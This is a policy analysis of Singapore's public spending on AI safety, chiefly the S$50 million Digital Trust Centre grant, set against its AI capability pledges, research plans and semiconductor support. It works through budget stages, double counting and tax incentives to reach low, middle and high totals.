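# Singapore's public spending on AI safety compared with its spending on AI and chips

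## The two sums and how Singapore pays for AI

Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, spends public money on both developing artificial intelligence and making it safe. In the budget speech of 16 February 2024, the government promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI talent, industry and compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on), according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore's economic potential* (2024), a release from the digital ministry, MDDI. The Digital Trust Centre, a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University that houses the Singapore AI Safety Institute, has a S$50 million grant. As a first comparison, that grant is about 5% of the sum promised for AI.

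The ratio is only a starting point because the two sums are not directly comparable. The grant began on 1 October 2022, and Mokhtar's *Singapore to invest $50 mil over next five years* gives its length as five years, so it should run out around September 2027. The pledge runs from 2024 to about 2029, so the two overlap for roughly three and a half years. The S$50 million also pays for work on privacy, digital identity and data sharing, and the centre took on the role of safety institute almost twenty months after the grant began. The S$1 billion is a pledge and the S$50 million is a multi-year award, so neither figure shows actual spending.

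### The strategy and the safety institute

The S$1 billion supports the National AI Strategy 2.0 (NAIS 2.0), which Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched in December 2023. It replaced a 2019 strategy that centred on a handful of flagship projects. The OECD's *Policy Navigator*, a database of national AI policies, describes the change as one "from projects to systems", meaning that the government now tries to build up everything AI depends on at once. The Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) has two goals: "excellence", which means advancing the field in a few chosen areas, and "empowerment", which means helping people and businesses to use AI with confidence. It sets out 15 actions for the following three to five years under ten "enablers": industry, government, research, talent, capabilities, placemaking, compute, data, trusted environment, and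 leadership in thought and action.

Safety falls mostly under "trusted environment", one of the ten headings. It also appears under basic research, where "responsible AI" is one of three themes, alongside AI that reasons better and AI that uses fewer resources. In 2024, MDDI presented safeguards as something Singapore needs "to enable AI adoption", and the government still describes the aim as trusted adoption in its May 2026 update to the strategy. If safety work is partly a way of getting more people to use AI, some spending will serve both purposes and can't be cleanly assigned to either.

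The 2026 update also describes a new National AI Council under Wong, now prime minister. Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* lists the council's three tasks: to direct the strategy, to commission AI "missions" in priority sectors, and to loosen regulations and free up resources so that AI solutions spread faster. These tasks are mainly about capability, although a body that directs the whole strategy could presumably steer safety work too.

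An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems for harmful behaviour, develops better ways of testing them and advises government on the results. Singapore gave this job to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA, the agency that works with the centre, lists four research areas in *About Trust Technologies*: methods for testing AI models, safe design and deployment, the risks of AI-generated content, and governance.

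According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the institute worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, leak data during routine work. It also worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety benchmarks into other languages, since a model that behaves well in English may fail in others. It studies emotional dependence on AI as well. *About Us* does not list licensing models or blocking their release among the institute's tasks.

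### Who holds the money

Five public bodies matter for the comparison. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) makes AI policy and announces most of the programmes. It was called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) until July 2024, so documents from the time of the 2024 pledge use the old initials. *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) attributes the new name to the ministry's wider role in the national digital agenda.

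The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is a statutory board under the ministry, meaning a public agency with its own legal identity. It promotes and regulates Singapore's digital industries. IMDA pays part of the Digital Trust Centre's grant, handles policy and foreign partnerships for the safety institute, and owns the AI Verify Foundation, which develops tools for testing AI. It also runs schemes that help companies adopt AI, so its budget includes spending on both AI safety and AI adoption.

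The National Research Foundation (NRF), part of the Prime Minister's Office, plans and funds public research. It pays the rest of the Digital Trust Centre's grant. It also backs the National AI Research and Development Plan, which has more than S$1 billion for public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030.

The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) mainly receives funding and runs its own research institutes. It led the consortium behind MERaLiON, a language model that understands speech in the accents and dialects of Southeast Asia, and it hosts a centre that has helped nearly 30 manufacturers use AI. In the agency's *RIE2030 turning the page*, chief executive Beh Kian Teik describes its task as carrying research through to real-world use.

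The Economic Development Board (EDB) persuades companies to invest in Singapore and helps them grow there. It matters most for the chip industry. EDB, IMDA and the business agency Enterprise Singapore jointly run Digital Industry Singapore, an office that works with technology firms.

These bodies draw on different parts of the state budget. MDDI and IMDA come under the digital ministry, NRF under the Prime Minister's Office, and A*STAR and EDB under the Ministry of Trade and Industry. The Ministry of Finance's *Revenue and Expenditure Estimates for the Financial Year 2026/2027* has a separate chapter for each, so anyone who wants a total for AI has to add up figures from all three chapters.

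### The research plans

Much of the research money comes from five-year plans, which have set Singapore's public research budget since 1991 and are now called Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE) plans. The Government of Singapore's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan* shows the budget growing from S$2 billion for 1991–1995 to S$37 billion for 2026–2030, and puts the current level at about 1% of the country's output. The plans cover all fields, and AI is a small part of them. The Digital Trust Centre's grant came from RIE2025, the plan for 2021–2025.

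The current plan, RIE2030, initially assigns S$31 billion to sectors, holds back S$5 billion for needs that may arise later, and sets aside S$1 billion for research infrastructure. One of the sectors, Smart Nation and Digital Economy, receives S$1.2 billion. It includes the Digital Trust Centre, quantum computing, cybersecurity and the dedicated funding for AI. But money for health, transport and manufacturing also funds AI projects, as does the S$8.9 billion for universities and A*STAR's institutes.

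The plan contains one estimate of AI spending across sectors. In a footnote, the Government of Singapore estimates that 7% of the RIE2025 budget was spent on initiatives explicitly linked to AI. That is nearly S$2 billion of the S$28 billion budget. The figure must include money that was committed but not yet paid out, because agencies will still be paying out some of it during RIE2030, according to the same footnote. The footnote gives no separate figure for safety.

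Even a finished plan's reported size depends on the date of the document. NRF's *Goals and Priorities Set under Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Plan* (2022) puts RIE2025 at S$25 billion, but by the launch of RIE2030 in December 2025 the official figure was S$28 billion. The S$3 billion difference is sixty times the Digital Trust Centre's grant. EDB used the later figure to report a 32% rise from RIE2025 to RIE2030. Measured from S$25 billion, the rise would be 48%.

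### Pledged, allocated, awarded, spent

Public money goes through several stages before anyone uses it, and news reports tend to mix them up.

A pledge is a public promise to spend a total amount, usually over several years, such as the S$1 billion pledged in 2024. Pledges are the easiest figures to find but the least precise, because they come with phrases such as "more than" and "up to".

An allocation assigns money to a ministry, sector or programme, such as the S$1.2 billion for the digital economy under RIE2030. The annual budget also contains allocations, and Singapore's Ministry of Finance publishes the amount that Parliament is to vote for each ministry. These totals give little information about spending on AI.

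A grant award commits money to a named recipient, such as the S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre. Another award went to Singtel, the telecommunications company, which received S$28 million of government funding for its AI work in June 2026, as Young (2026) reported in *Singtel lands S$28 million funding from government for AI push*. That is more than half the five-year grant to the Digital Trust Centre, which houses the safety institute. The public generally learns of awards one at a time, when the government or the recipient announces them.

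Actual spending is what the government has paid out, and it can differ greatly from what was planned. The digital ministry's administration programme, which covers its headquarters, spent S$298.8 million in the 2023 financial year. For 2024, tables from Singapore's Ministry of Finance give an initial estimate of S$307.6 million and a revised one of S$110.4 million, a drop of almost two thirds within a year. The drop doesn't prove underspending, since a transfer of duties to another programme could explain much of it. But it does show that an early estimate can be a poor guide to later payments, and a five-year pledge leaves more room for change than a one-year budget.

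The Government of Singapore's yearly accounts list both estimated and actual development spending, but they are little help here because they sort it by ministry and programme, not by technology. Trends are also hard to follow because Singapore's Ministry of Finance changed its accounting categories between the 2025 and 2026 financial years, and will publish the 2025 results in the new categories only in 2027. The best public figure for AI safety is therefore the award to the Digital Trust Centre, though it is much harder to establish how much of the award the centre has spent, and on what.

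### What counts as capability and what as safety

In this report, capability spending is public money meant to make AI more powerful, more available or more widely used. It includes money for a supercomputer or for a course that teaches accountants to use a chatbot. Safety spending is public money for research, testing or oversight meant to reduce harm from AI systems. The safety share is safety spending divided by capability spending over the same period. Some spending counts as neither, such as research on digital identity that has nothing to do with AI.

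Both definitions depend on the purpose of the spending, and purposes can overlap. For example, a tool that tests a hospital's chatbot with a thousand questions and counts the wrong answers can catch errors that make the chatbot a poor product, such as the wrong visiting hours, and errors that make it dangerous, such as the wrong dose of a drug. Funding the tool is capability spending if the funder wanted better products that more hospitals would buy, and safety spending if the funder wanted to protect patients. Often the funder wanted both, and the fairest approach is then to use a high estimate that counts the tool as safety spending and a low one that leaves it out.

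Project Moonshot, one of the AI Verify Foundation's tools, combines benchmarking, which scores a model on set questions, with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. RIE2030 includes an AI security programme that covers attacks on AI systems, and protecting against these fits the definition of safety. The programme also covers using AI to defend computer networks, which is closer to capability.

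Some safety funding is also included in sums that appear to be only for AI capability. The Government of Singapore plans to fund AI safety and security research partly through new AI research centres, which are part of the S$1 billion research plan. A comparison that counts this money as safety spending has to subtract it from capability spending to avoid counting it twice.

Calculating capability spending means adding up the AI pledges and deciding whether to include support for the chip industry. Safety spending consists of the part of the Digital Trust Centre's grant that pays for AI safety, plus the money for AI Verify and similar work. Both sums are needed to calculate the safety share, adjust for Singapore's size, compare the result with other countries' figures and judge whether it is large or small.

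## Adding up the money pledged for AI capability

### The 2024 pledge and its breakdown

The total starts with the 2024 AI pledge for compute, talent and industry. In the budget speech, which the Ministry of Finance published as *C. Pursuing Better Growth And Jobs*, Lawrence Wong said part of the money would secure access to advanced chips. He also wanted leading companies to set up corporate teams in Singapore, called AI Centres of Excellence, to apply AI to practical problems.

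Two weeks later, on 1 March 2024, the digital ministry (MDDI) gave a partial breakdown. It listed up to S$500 million for computing power, more than S$20 million over three years for scholarships and overseas internships, and S$7 million for a faster master's degree. It gave no figure for a new visiting professors scheme.

EDB's *Singapore goes full throttle on AI to secure future for workforce* (2024), a reprint of a Straits Times article, gives more detail. The ministry planned to buy or lease graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. It would lease some from outside providers and install others in the facilities of the government or its research partners. The master's programme would offer 50 Singaporeans a research degree shortened to one year. The first five visiting professors would each spend at least a fifth of their time on the collaboration.

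The published amounts total about S$527 million, including S$500 million for computing power. That leaves roughly S$473 million, nearly half of the pledge, without a published breakdown. The gap could be larger, since the S$500 million is a maximum and the S$1 billion pledged is a minimum. Much of the remaining money is presumably for industry, the only purpose in Wong's speech for which the ministry gave no figure. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Parliament that the government wanted to work with 100 companies on AI centres, in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2024* (2024).

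### What the pledge has paid for so far

There appears to be no public account of how much of the pledge the government has spent. When Gerald Giam, a member of parliament, asked in February 2026 for the projected spending on an "AI-empowered economy", MDDI (2026) gave no figure and referred him to the coming budget. The 2026 budget speech contained no total for AI either.

Still, the government had awarded eight visiting professorships by January 2026, three more than it had planned for the first batch, according to *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (Teo, 2026).

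The clearest purchase of computing power is Aspire 2B, a national research supercomputer that opened in June 2026. It has more than 1,500 Nvidia H200 chips and four times the computing power of its two predecessors combined, as Koh reported in *Singapore launches new AI supercomputer to boost climate, healthcare research* (2026). More than 9,000 public researchers can use it for work ranging from weather forecasting to training language models.

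But it is unclear whether the 2024 pledge paid for Aspire 2B. NSCC Singapore's *Singapore Launches Next Generation Supercomputer to Scale AI Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the machine as part of a S$270 million national investment. Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, announced that sum in October 2024, at the opening of the earlier supercomputers. According to *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Launch of The National Supercomputing Centre*, the money was for new machines, training specialists and supporting the wider field. The centre's chief executive told Koh that part of it had already been spent on training 1,000 specialists.

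The S$270 million could be part of the S$500 million pledged for computing power. The government announced both in the same year, and the grant fits the ministry's plan to install chips with a research partner. But the money comes from NRF, which had already put S$200 million into supercomputing in 2019. Chia (2024), in *$270m boost to nurture specialists, build next-gen supercomputers*, calls the new grant the second tranche of that funding, to be paid over three years, which would make it part of a programme older than the pledge. The official descriptions don't link the two sums, so a careful total has to allow for both readings.

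The Enterprise Compute Initiative raises the same problem. Wong announced it on 18 February 2025 with up to S$150 million in funding, according to EDB's *Budget 2025 more support for Singapore firms to tap AI solutions financing* (2025). It helps companies that have outgrown ready-made AI tools build their own. According to *Programme details* from DISG, the office that runs the scheme, a company gets cloud credits (prepaid computing time) from Google, Microsoft or Amazon and has up to six months to build a first working version of its product. The government pays 70% of the consulting costs, up to S$105,000 per company.

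If the whole S$150 million were spent on consulting at the maximum rate, it would cover about 1,430 companies. The initiative serves two of the 2024 pledge's purposes, compute and industry, and DISG ties it to the same national strategy. But Wong announced it in a later budget as newly set aside money, so it may be separate from that pledge. If the initiative and the S$270 million for supercomputers were both funded from the S$500 million, they would use S$420 million of it.

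### The AI research plan

The second large sum is the S$1 billion or more for the AI research plan, which runs from 2025 to 2030. Teo announced it on 24 January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) divides it into fundamental research, applied research and talent.

The fundamental part will set up research centres inside public institutions. They will work on AI that uses less energy and data, on new methods, on general-purpose AI, and on responsible AI, which is at least partly safety work. Teo connected the efficiency work to Singapore's limits, since the country already has one of the region's densest concentrations of data centres and any expansion has to fit a target of net-zero emissions by 2050. The applied part is meant to bring AI into fields such as manufacturing and health. The talent part runs from school pupils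 training for the AI Olympiad to university professors.

The split between the parts is not public. He Ting Ru, another member of parliament, asked for it a month after the launch, and MDDI (2026) answered that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", so that it can respond to new opportunities. This is reasonable for a research fund, since a fixed split would commit the government to choices made before it knew which projects were good. But it means outsiders can only treat the S$1 billion as a single sum.

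Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* that the plan follows an earlier tranche of more than S$500 million for 2019 to 2023. The yearly rate has therefore roughly doubled, from about S$100 million to about S$200 million. The totals here exclude the older tranche because it predates the 2024 pledge and almost all of it predates NAIS 2.0. They also exclude a further US$50 million that the government announced in 2022. MDDI (2026) reports that this money expanded an apprenticeship programme, which has trained more than 400 AI practitioners since 2018, and created a research fellowship with four holders so far.

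### Does the research plan add to the 2024 pledge?

The total depends mostly on whether the research plan's money is separate from the 2024 pledge. Singapore has promised at least S$2 billion for AI capability if it is, but much closer to S$1 billion if the plan largely describes the same money again.

The official release calls the plan an "additional investment", but that does not establish that the money is separate from the 2024 pledge. The main text of the release mentions the national strategy and earlier research under the RIE plans, but not the pledge. Lee calls the money the second tranche of public funding for AI research, so "additional" could mean on top of the S$500 million from 2019 to 2023. On that reading, the word would be accurate whether or not the plan overlaps with the pledge.

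The funding sources are better evidence. Lee reports that the research plan's money comes from both RIE2025 and RIE2030. RIE2030 funding starts in April 2026, according to NRF, so the first year or so of the plan presumably depends on RIE2025. In the 2024 budget speech, Wong announced the AI pledge separately from a S$3 billion top-up for RIE2025. The top-up was for research in areas such as manufacturing, health and the digital economy, and the pledge was for compute, talent and industry. This suggests that the pledge and the research plan draw on different budgets.

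Wong did not say which budget would fund the pledge, so some of the money could still pass through the RIE plans, especially the parts for computing and talent.

The two sums also show one clear sign of overlap. The ministry's breakdown of the 2024 pledge included the visiting professorships, and Lee lists them among what the research plan will support. The government either moved the scheme from one source of funding to the other or is paying for it from both. The amount is probably small, since the scheme has supported only eight projects, but it shows that the boundary between the two sums is not firm. Any other overlaps are most likely to be in spending on talent, which both sums cover.

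The pledge and the research plan are unlikely to overlap completely, because buying chips for companies is not among the plan's three areas. If the government spends S$500 million of the pledge on chips outside the plan, at most about half of the pledge can also be part of the plan, and the two together come to at least S$1.5 billion. Most likely, the two are largely separate, with some shared spending on talent and perhaps on computers for researchers.

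The plan's money is already included in the S$28 billion RIE2025 budget and the S$37 billion RIE2030 budget. The "additional" S$1 billion therefore doesn't increase the total research budget, and adding it to either figure would count it twice.

### The 2026 budget and the awards that followed

Wong's February 2026 budget speech contained many AI measures but hardly any sums. In the Ministry of Finance's *C. Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*, he argues that Singapore's advantage lies in using AI well and quickly rather than in building the largest models. To that end, he set up the National AI Council and announced national AI missions in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. He also promised tailored help for companies that want to rebuild their business around AI, wider grants for smaller firms, a new AI park, and six months of free access to premium AI tools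 for people who take certain courses.

All of this is capability spending under the definition used here, but the speech gives no budget for the council, the missions or the park. The only measure with a precise figure is a tax deduction, and the figure is a limit per company. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Annex C-1* (2026), a business can deduct 400% of its AI spending from its taxable income, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year, for the tax assessment years 2027 and 2028.

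This deduction could cost the state roughly S$25,500 for each company that claims the full amount. A company that spends S$50,000 on AI would normally deduct that amount, saving S$8,500 at Singapore's 17% corporate tax rate. Under the scheme it deducts S$200,000 and saves S$34,000. The state would forgo about S$25.5 million a year if 1,000 companies claimed the full amount, and about S$255 million if 10,000 did, which is more than one year of the 2024 pledge. Companies can't turn the deduction into cash, so a firm without taxable profits gains nothing from it straight away, which should hold the cost down. The totals leave out the deduction because there is no official estimate of how many companies will claim it.

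The awards later in the year are easier to count. The first was the S$28 million for Singtel in June 2026. Young describes it as a partnership with DISG that could strengthen Singapore's "AI sovereign capabilities", meaning its ability to run AI without depending on foreign providers.

On 21 October, the business agency Enterprise Singapore set aside more than S$45 million over three years to help small and medium-sized manufacturers adopt AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore sets aside 35 mln USD to help advanced manufacturers adopt AI* (2026). The companies will get ready-made tools for tasks such as product design, production scheduling and predicting when machines need repair, as described in CNA's *More than S$45 million set aside to help Singapore manufacturers adopt AI* (2026). Enterprise Singapore is preparing similar schemes for logistics and wholesale trade, so this spending will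 probably grow.

The largest award followed six days later, when the government committed S$150 million to Marvel-AI, a programme led by A*STAR that uses AI and robots to discover new materials. AI models propose a material, robots make and test it, and the models use the result to propose the next one. In one example, the system made 75 polymer samples in 24 hours, about 25 times as many as human researchers could make, according to *Singapore invests S$150 million in AI materials discovery platform* (Cher, 2026). The S$150 million is initial funding from RIE2030, according to *Singapore unveils new initiatives to help companies harness AI* (Subhani, 2026).

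Subhani also reports that the help for ambitious companies has begun with 24 firms, including the banks DBS, OCBC and UOB, Singapore Airlines and Singtel. Singtel therefore appears under two programmes, which makes its total support hard to work out. The most recent announcement, on 18 November 2026, was of the government's AI missions for finance. *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (Low, 2026) lists their aims as preventing financial crime, improving access to financing, and making transactions by AI agents safe. The last aim could count partly as safety. The totals below include no money for these missions.

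### How totals go wrong

The easiest mistake is to confuse sums of the same size. The government has made two separate pledges of "more than S$1 billion" over five years for AI, and RIE2030 sets aside another S$1 billion for research infrastructure in all fields. There are also two sums of about S$500 million, one for chips from 2024 and one for research between 2019 and 2023, and two of S$150 million, for the Enterprise Compute Initiative and for Marvel-AI. A reader who sees the same figure in two articles may mistake two programmes for one, or count one programme twice. The year and the stated purpose are the safest way to tell programmes apart.

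Counting private money also inflates the totals. Eco-Business' *Singapore dominates Southeast Asia AI funding as investment surges* (2026) uses "AI funding" to mean capital that companies have raised from investors, which is a poor measure of state spending. The more than 60 AI centres that Wong mentioned in his 2026 speech are also mainly corporate investments. The government helped to launch them and may have subsidised some, but only the subsidies would count as public spending, and their size is not public. The Enterprise Compute Initiative combines public and private support. DISG describes the cloud credits as coming from the technology companies, so the credits' market value should not be added to the S$150 million.

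Double counting is harder to spot, because each announcement is correct on its own. Marvel-AI's S$150 million is an award to A*STAR's programme, part of the AI missions, and funded by RIE2030. It may also fall under the research plan, which funds applied AI in manufacturing from the same budget. A total that listed each of these separately could count the same money several times. The help for manufacturers appeared in the news twice within a week, first with its S$45 million figure and then among the new initiatives that Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong announced at the same time as Marvel-AI.

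Press reports can also get the currency wrong. VietnamPlus' *Singapore spends 270 million USD on AI infrastructure, human resources* gives the supercomputing money in US dollars, although Heng announced it in Singapore dollars. At the exchange rate Xinhua used in October 2026, US$270 million would be about S$345 million, so the error inflates the amount by about S$75 million. VietnamPlus also gives "120 million USD" for a programme for AI in scientific research, which Wong announced in October 2024. Given the other error, this is very likely S$120 million.

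### Low, middle and high totals

The low total counts only the 2024 pledge, on the assumption that all the money announced later came out of it. This is a strict minimum and probably too low, because chips for companies don't fit into the research plan.

The middle total adds the research plan to the pledge and assumes that these two sums pay for all the smaller programmes. This is possible because the supercomputers and the Enterprise Compute Initiative fit within the S$500 million for computing power, Singtel's award and the help for manufacturers fit easily into the S$473 million that has no breakdown, and Marvel-AI and the science programme fit into the research plan. The middle total is the most plausible of the three, because the pledge and the plan seem to draw on different budgets and their known overlap is small.

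The high total counts every programme separately, so it is accurate only if all the smaller ones are new money, which is unlikely for Marvel-AI in particular. It also counts the whole supercomputing grant as AI funding, although researchers use the machines for other work too.

True spending could still be higher than the high total, because all three totals cover only money that the government has announced under an AI label. If AI received the same 7% share of RIE2030 that the government estimates for RIE2025, AI research alone would get about S$2.6 billion, well over twice the size of the AI research plan. The tax deduction and the 2026 measures without a budget would add to this.

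The periods also differ. The pledge and the research plan each come to about S$200 million a year and overlap from 2025 to about 2029, so the middle total is roughly S$400 million a year in that period. The table uses the announced minimum where the government said "more than" and the announced maximum where it said "up to". It excludes support for the chip industry. A dash means the item is counted as part of a larger sum in that total.

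| Item | Announced | Period | Low (S$ million) | Middle (S$ million) | High (S$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AI pledge | February 2024 | 2024 to about 2029 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI research plan | January 2026 | 2025 to 2030 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Supercomputing grant | October 2024 | three years | – | – | 270 |
| AI for scientific research | October 2024 | not stated | – | – | 120 |
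| Enterprise Compute Initiative | February 2025 | from 2025 | – | – | 150 |
| Singtel award | June 2026 | not stated | – | – | 28 |
| AI for smaller manufacturers | October 2026 | three years | – | – | 45 |
| Marvel-AI | October 2026 | initial funding | – | – | 150 |
| **Total** | | | **1,000** | **2,000** | **2,763** |

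## Deciding whether to count support for the chip industry

Singapore supplies more than 10% of the world's chips and makes a fifth of the world's chip-making equipment, according to the 2025 budget speech (Singapore Budget, *Advancing Our Growth Frontier*). The government funds chip research centres, whose budgets it announces, and offers companies tax relief, grants and loans, whose cost is much harder to find. The research money alone comes to as much as S$1.66 billion. Adding it to the middle total of S$2 billion for AI would cut the safety share by almost half, so whether to count chip support matters more than most of the choices so far.

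### Research money with a published figure

The largest sum is S$800 million for a RIE2030 semiconductor programme led by A*STAR and EDB. A*STAR's *Committee of Supply (COS) 2026* (2026) names two main subjects: advanced packaging, which combines several chips into one faster unit, and advanced photonics, which uses light to carry data. The same announcement includes an unrelated S$800 million for research on cutting carbon emissions.

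The next largest is about S$500 million for a chip research plant in Tampines, which A*STAR plans to open in 2027. Chip factories are so expensive that a small company can rarely test a new design on industrial machines. The plant will let companies, universities and public researchers share such machines, along with cleanrooms and staff, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *National Semiconductor Translation and Innovation Centre (R&D Fab)*. It will work on packaging first. This S$500 million is separate from the equal sum for computing power in the 2024 AI pledge.

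Three smaller centres also have published budgets. The newest has S$60 million for power electronics, the chips that control electric current in devices such as car chargers. The Online Citizen's *Singapore to invest S$800 million in semiconductor research* (2026) puts its launch no later than April 2026. An earlier centre received about S$180 million from RIE2025 for flat optics (very thin lenses) and silicon photonics, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *National Semiconductor Translation and Innovation Centre (NSTIC)* (2024). The third makes chips from gallium nitride, a material suited to compact communications equipment, and cost S$123 million, according to The Straits Times' *New $123m advanced facility launched, gives local semiconductor firms a leg-up*.

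| Programme | Amount reported in | S$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Flat optics and silicon photonics | 2024 | about 180 |
| Chip research plant in Tampines | 2025 | about 500 |
| Gallium nitride centre | 2025 | 123 |
| RIE2030 semiconductor programme | 2026 | 800 |
| Power electronics centre | 2026 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **about 1,663** |

The five sums probably don't overlap, but if they do, the total is too high. The RIE2030 programme will also bring together the work of the national chip centres, so some of its S$800 million could pay for them. If the programme paid for the whole Tampines plant, the total would fall to about S$1.16 billion. But the government announced the plant ten months before the programme, and EDB describes the S$60 million as "another" investment, both of which suggest that the money is separate.

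### How S$500 million became S$1 billion

On 18 February 2025, the day of the budget speech, The Edge Malaysia reported that Singapore planned to invest about S$1 billion in a new semiconductor research facility, twice the real figure. In the speech, Wong promised to renew the country's research buildings for biotechnology and medical devices, then promised the chip facility, and then said, "These developments will cost about $1 billion." Because he mentioned the chip facility last, a reporter working quickly could easily attribute the whole sum to it.

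The split became public on 5 March, when Gan Kim Yong told Parliament that S$500 million was for chips and S$500 million for biomedical research (Mothership, *New S$500 million semiconductor R&D facility to open in Tampines*, 2025). Relying on the February report would overstate chip funding by S$500 million, ten times the Digital Trust Centre's grant. Treating the two reports as separate projects would give a total of S$1.5 billion for a plant that costs S$500 million.

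### What the investment incentives give a company

Besides supporting research centres, Singapore offers incentives to companies that build or expand in the country. The three main incentives are the Pioneer Certificate, the Investment Allowance and the Refundable Investment Credit. Chip makers are likely candidates because their factories need so much capital.

A hypothetical example shows how they differ. A company builds a chip plant for S$100 million and makes a taxable profit of S$20 million a year. At Singapore's 17% corporate tax rate, it would normally owe S$3.4 million a year, or S$17 million over five years.

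With a Pioneer Certificate, the company pays no corporate tax on income from the approved product. The exemption lasts five years from the start of commercial production, so this company would save the full S$17 million. In return, it must invest at least S$44 million and hire at least 30 more skilled employees by the fifth year, according to EDB's *Pioneer Industries (Manufacturing)*. It must also bring in technology or skills well ahead of what is usual in Singapore. EDB can extend the exemption if the company commits to expanding further, and PwC's *Tax credits and incentives* (2025) gives a range of five to 15 years per project.

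The *Economic Expansion Incentives (Relief from Income Tax) Act 1967* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1967) gives the minister the power to grant the certificate and to assign that power to a public body. In practice, companies apply to EDB and report their progress to it. A company that breaks the conditions can lose the exemption and have to repay the tax it saved.

A new minimum tax has made the exemption much less valuable to large multinationals. If a group has annual revenue of at least €750 million and pays an effective rate below 15% in Singapore, the government charges a top-up tax to make up the difference. If the invented company belonged to such a group and was its only business in Singapore, the top-up could take back up to S$15 million of the S$17 million saved.

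Under the Investment Allowance, the state exempts from tax an amount of profit equal to a percentage of what a company spends on equipment and buildings. The agency in charge approves each project and sets the percentage, up to 100%. At 50%, the invented company could earn S$50 million free of tax, which would save it S$8.5 million. Enterprise Singapore can approve an allowance of 100% for automation projects, but PwC gives a limit of S$10 million per project, so the saving is at most S$1.7 million.

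The Refundable Investment Credit, introduced in the 2024 budget, works more like a grant. EDB or Enterprise Singapore agrees to cover 10%, 30% or 50% of a project's approved costs, which can include buildings, machinery and wages. According to EDB's *Refundable Investment Credit*, the agency sets the rate before the project starts. The lowest rate requires an investment of at least S$3 million and eight employees. The highest requires S$7 million, 18 employees and a project far more advanced than the industry norm.

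At the 30% rate, the invented company would receive a credit of S$30 million if all its spending qualified. If it claimed the whole amount at once, the credit would cancel S$13.6 million of tax over the next four years, and the state would pay out the remaining S$16.4 million in cash. IRAS, the tax authority, explains in *Refundable Investment Credit (RIC)* that a company can't deduct costs that the state has already covered. The company would therefore lose deductions on S$30 million. These would have been worth S$5.1 million, which brings the net cost to the state down to about S$25 million, or a quarter of the price of the plant.

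A company can also use the credit to pay the top-up tax, so the credit keeps its value for the largest groups. Tax law treats it as a government grant. There is therefore a stronger case for counting it as public spending than for counting the other two incentives, which only reduce the tax the state collects.

### The cost per company

The government does not appear to publish what each company receives. In 2021 Louis Chua, a member of parliament, asked how many multinationals had received each incentive and what average tax rates they paid. Gan, then trade minister, replied that about 600 multinational groups had received incentives in ten years, less than a tenth of those with a presence in Singapore (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Written reply to PQ on Pioneer Certificate Incentive*, 2021). He gave the official rates for two schemes but no averages, because effective rates vary with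 each company's situation.

The law also makes disclosure difficult. When the minister assigns the power to grant incentives to a public body, that body's officials may not pass a company's information to anyone outside the public sector unless the company consents or the minister approves the release. A total for the whole chip industry would presumably raise fewer problems than figures for individual companies, since it need not reveal any one firm's terms.

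Some larger sums in the budget are too broad to use in this comparison. The government added S$2 billion to the National Productivity Fund in 2024 for the new credit and other investment promotion, according to EDB's *New refundable investment credit for high-value economic activities* (2024). It added another S$3 billion in 2025, when Wong said that Singapore "cannot afford to outbid the major economies" but still had to set money aside. The fund serves all industries, and the 2025 money is also for training workers and raising business productivity. No published figure shows how much of either top-up is for chips.

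### What Micron and GlobalFoundries disclose

Company accounts contain a little of the information that the government leaves out. Micron, an American memory maker with large factories in Singapore, reported that tax incentives reduced its tax bill by US$1.05 billion in its 2025 financial year. The figure is from the tax note in its annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Income Taxes*. At late 2026 exchange rates, it is about S$1.35 billion, more than the minimum that Singapore pledged for AI over five years.

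Some of the tax benefit may not have come from Singapore. Micron has tax incentives in several countries and names only Singapore as an example, so Singapore's share may be large, but the note doesn't include the figure. The amount also varies greatly from year to year. In 2023 and 2024, Micron earned so little that the benefit was not material, meaning it was too small to matter to investors. The incentives expire at various dates up to 2034, and some depend on Micron keeping enough staff and operations.

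The 2025 figure is probably out of date. Micron (2026) reported a net profit of US$28.24 billion for the three months to 28 May 2026, nearly three times its pre-tax profit for the whole of the 2025 financial year. Its tax relief could have grown as quickly, although the 15% minimum tax may have limited the relief.

GlobalFoundries, which makes chips designed by other companies, also receives direct support. Its *Form 20-F*, the annual report for 2025, lists a cut in government subsidies, or a demand to repay them, among the risks to its business. The company received US$315 million in government grants that year, mainly from programmes in Singapore and the United States, according to Public Technologies' *GF FY 2025 income tax expense falls to USD 23 million (75%)*, an AI-written summary of the report. The summary doesn't split the grants by country, and most of the money could be American,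 so the figure can't be included in a total for Singapore.

EDB also agreed to lend money to GlobalFoundries, which began building a US$4 billion plant in Singapore in June 2021 "in partnership with" EDB and with money from some of its customers (GlobalFoundries, 2021). Less than three months later, the company's Singapore subsidiary signed GlobalFoundries' *Term Loan Facility Agreement* (2021), and the parent company guaranteed repayment. The loan may have helped to pay for the plant. Unlike a grant, a loan is meant to be repaid, so only the subsidy in it, such as an interest rate below what a bank would charge, should count as spending.

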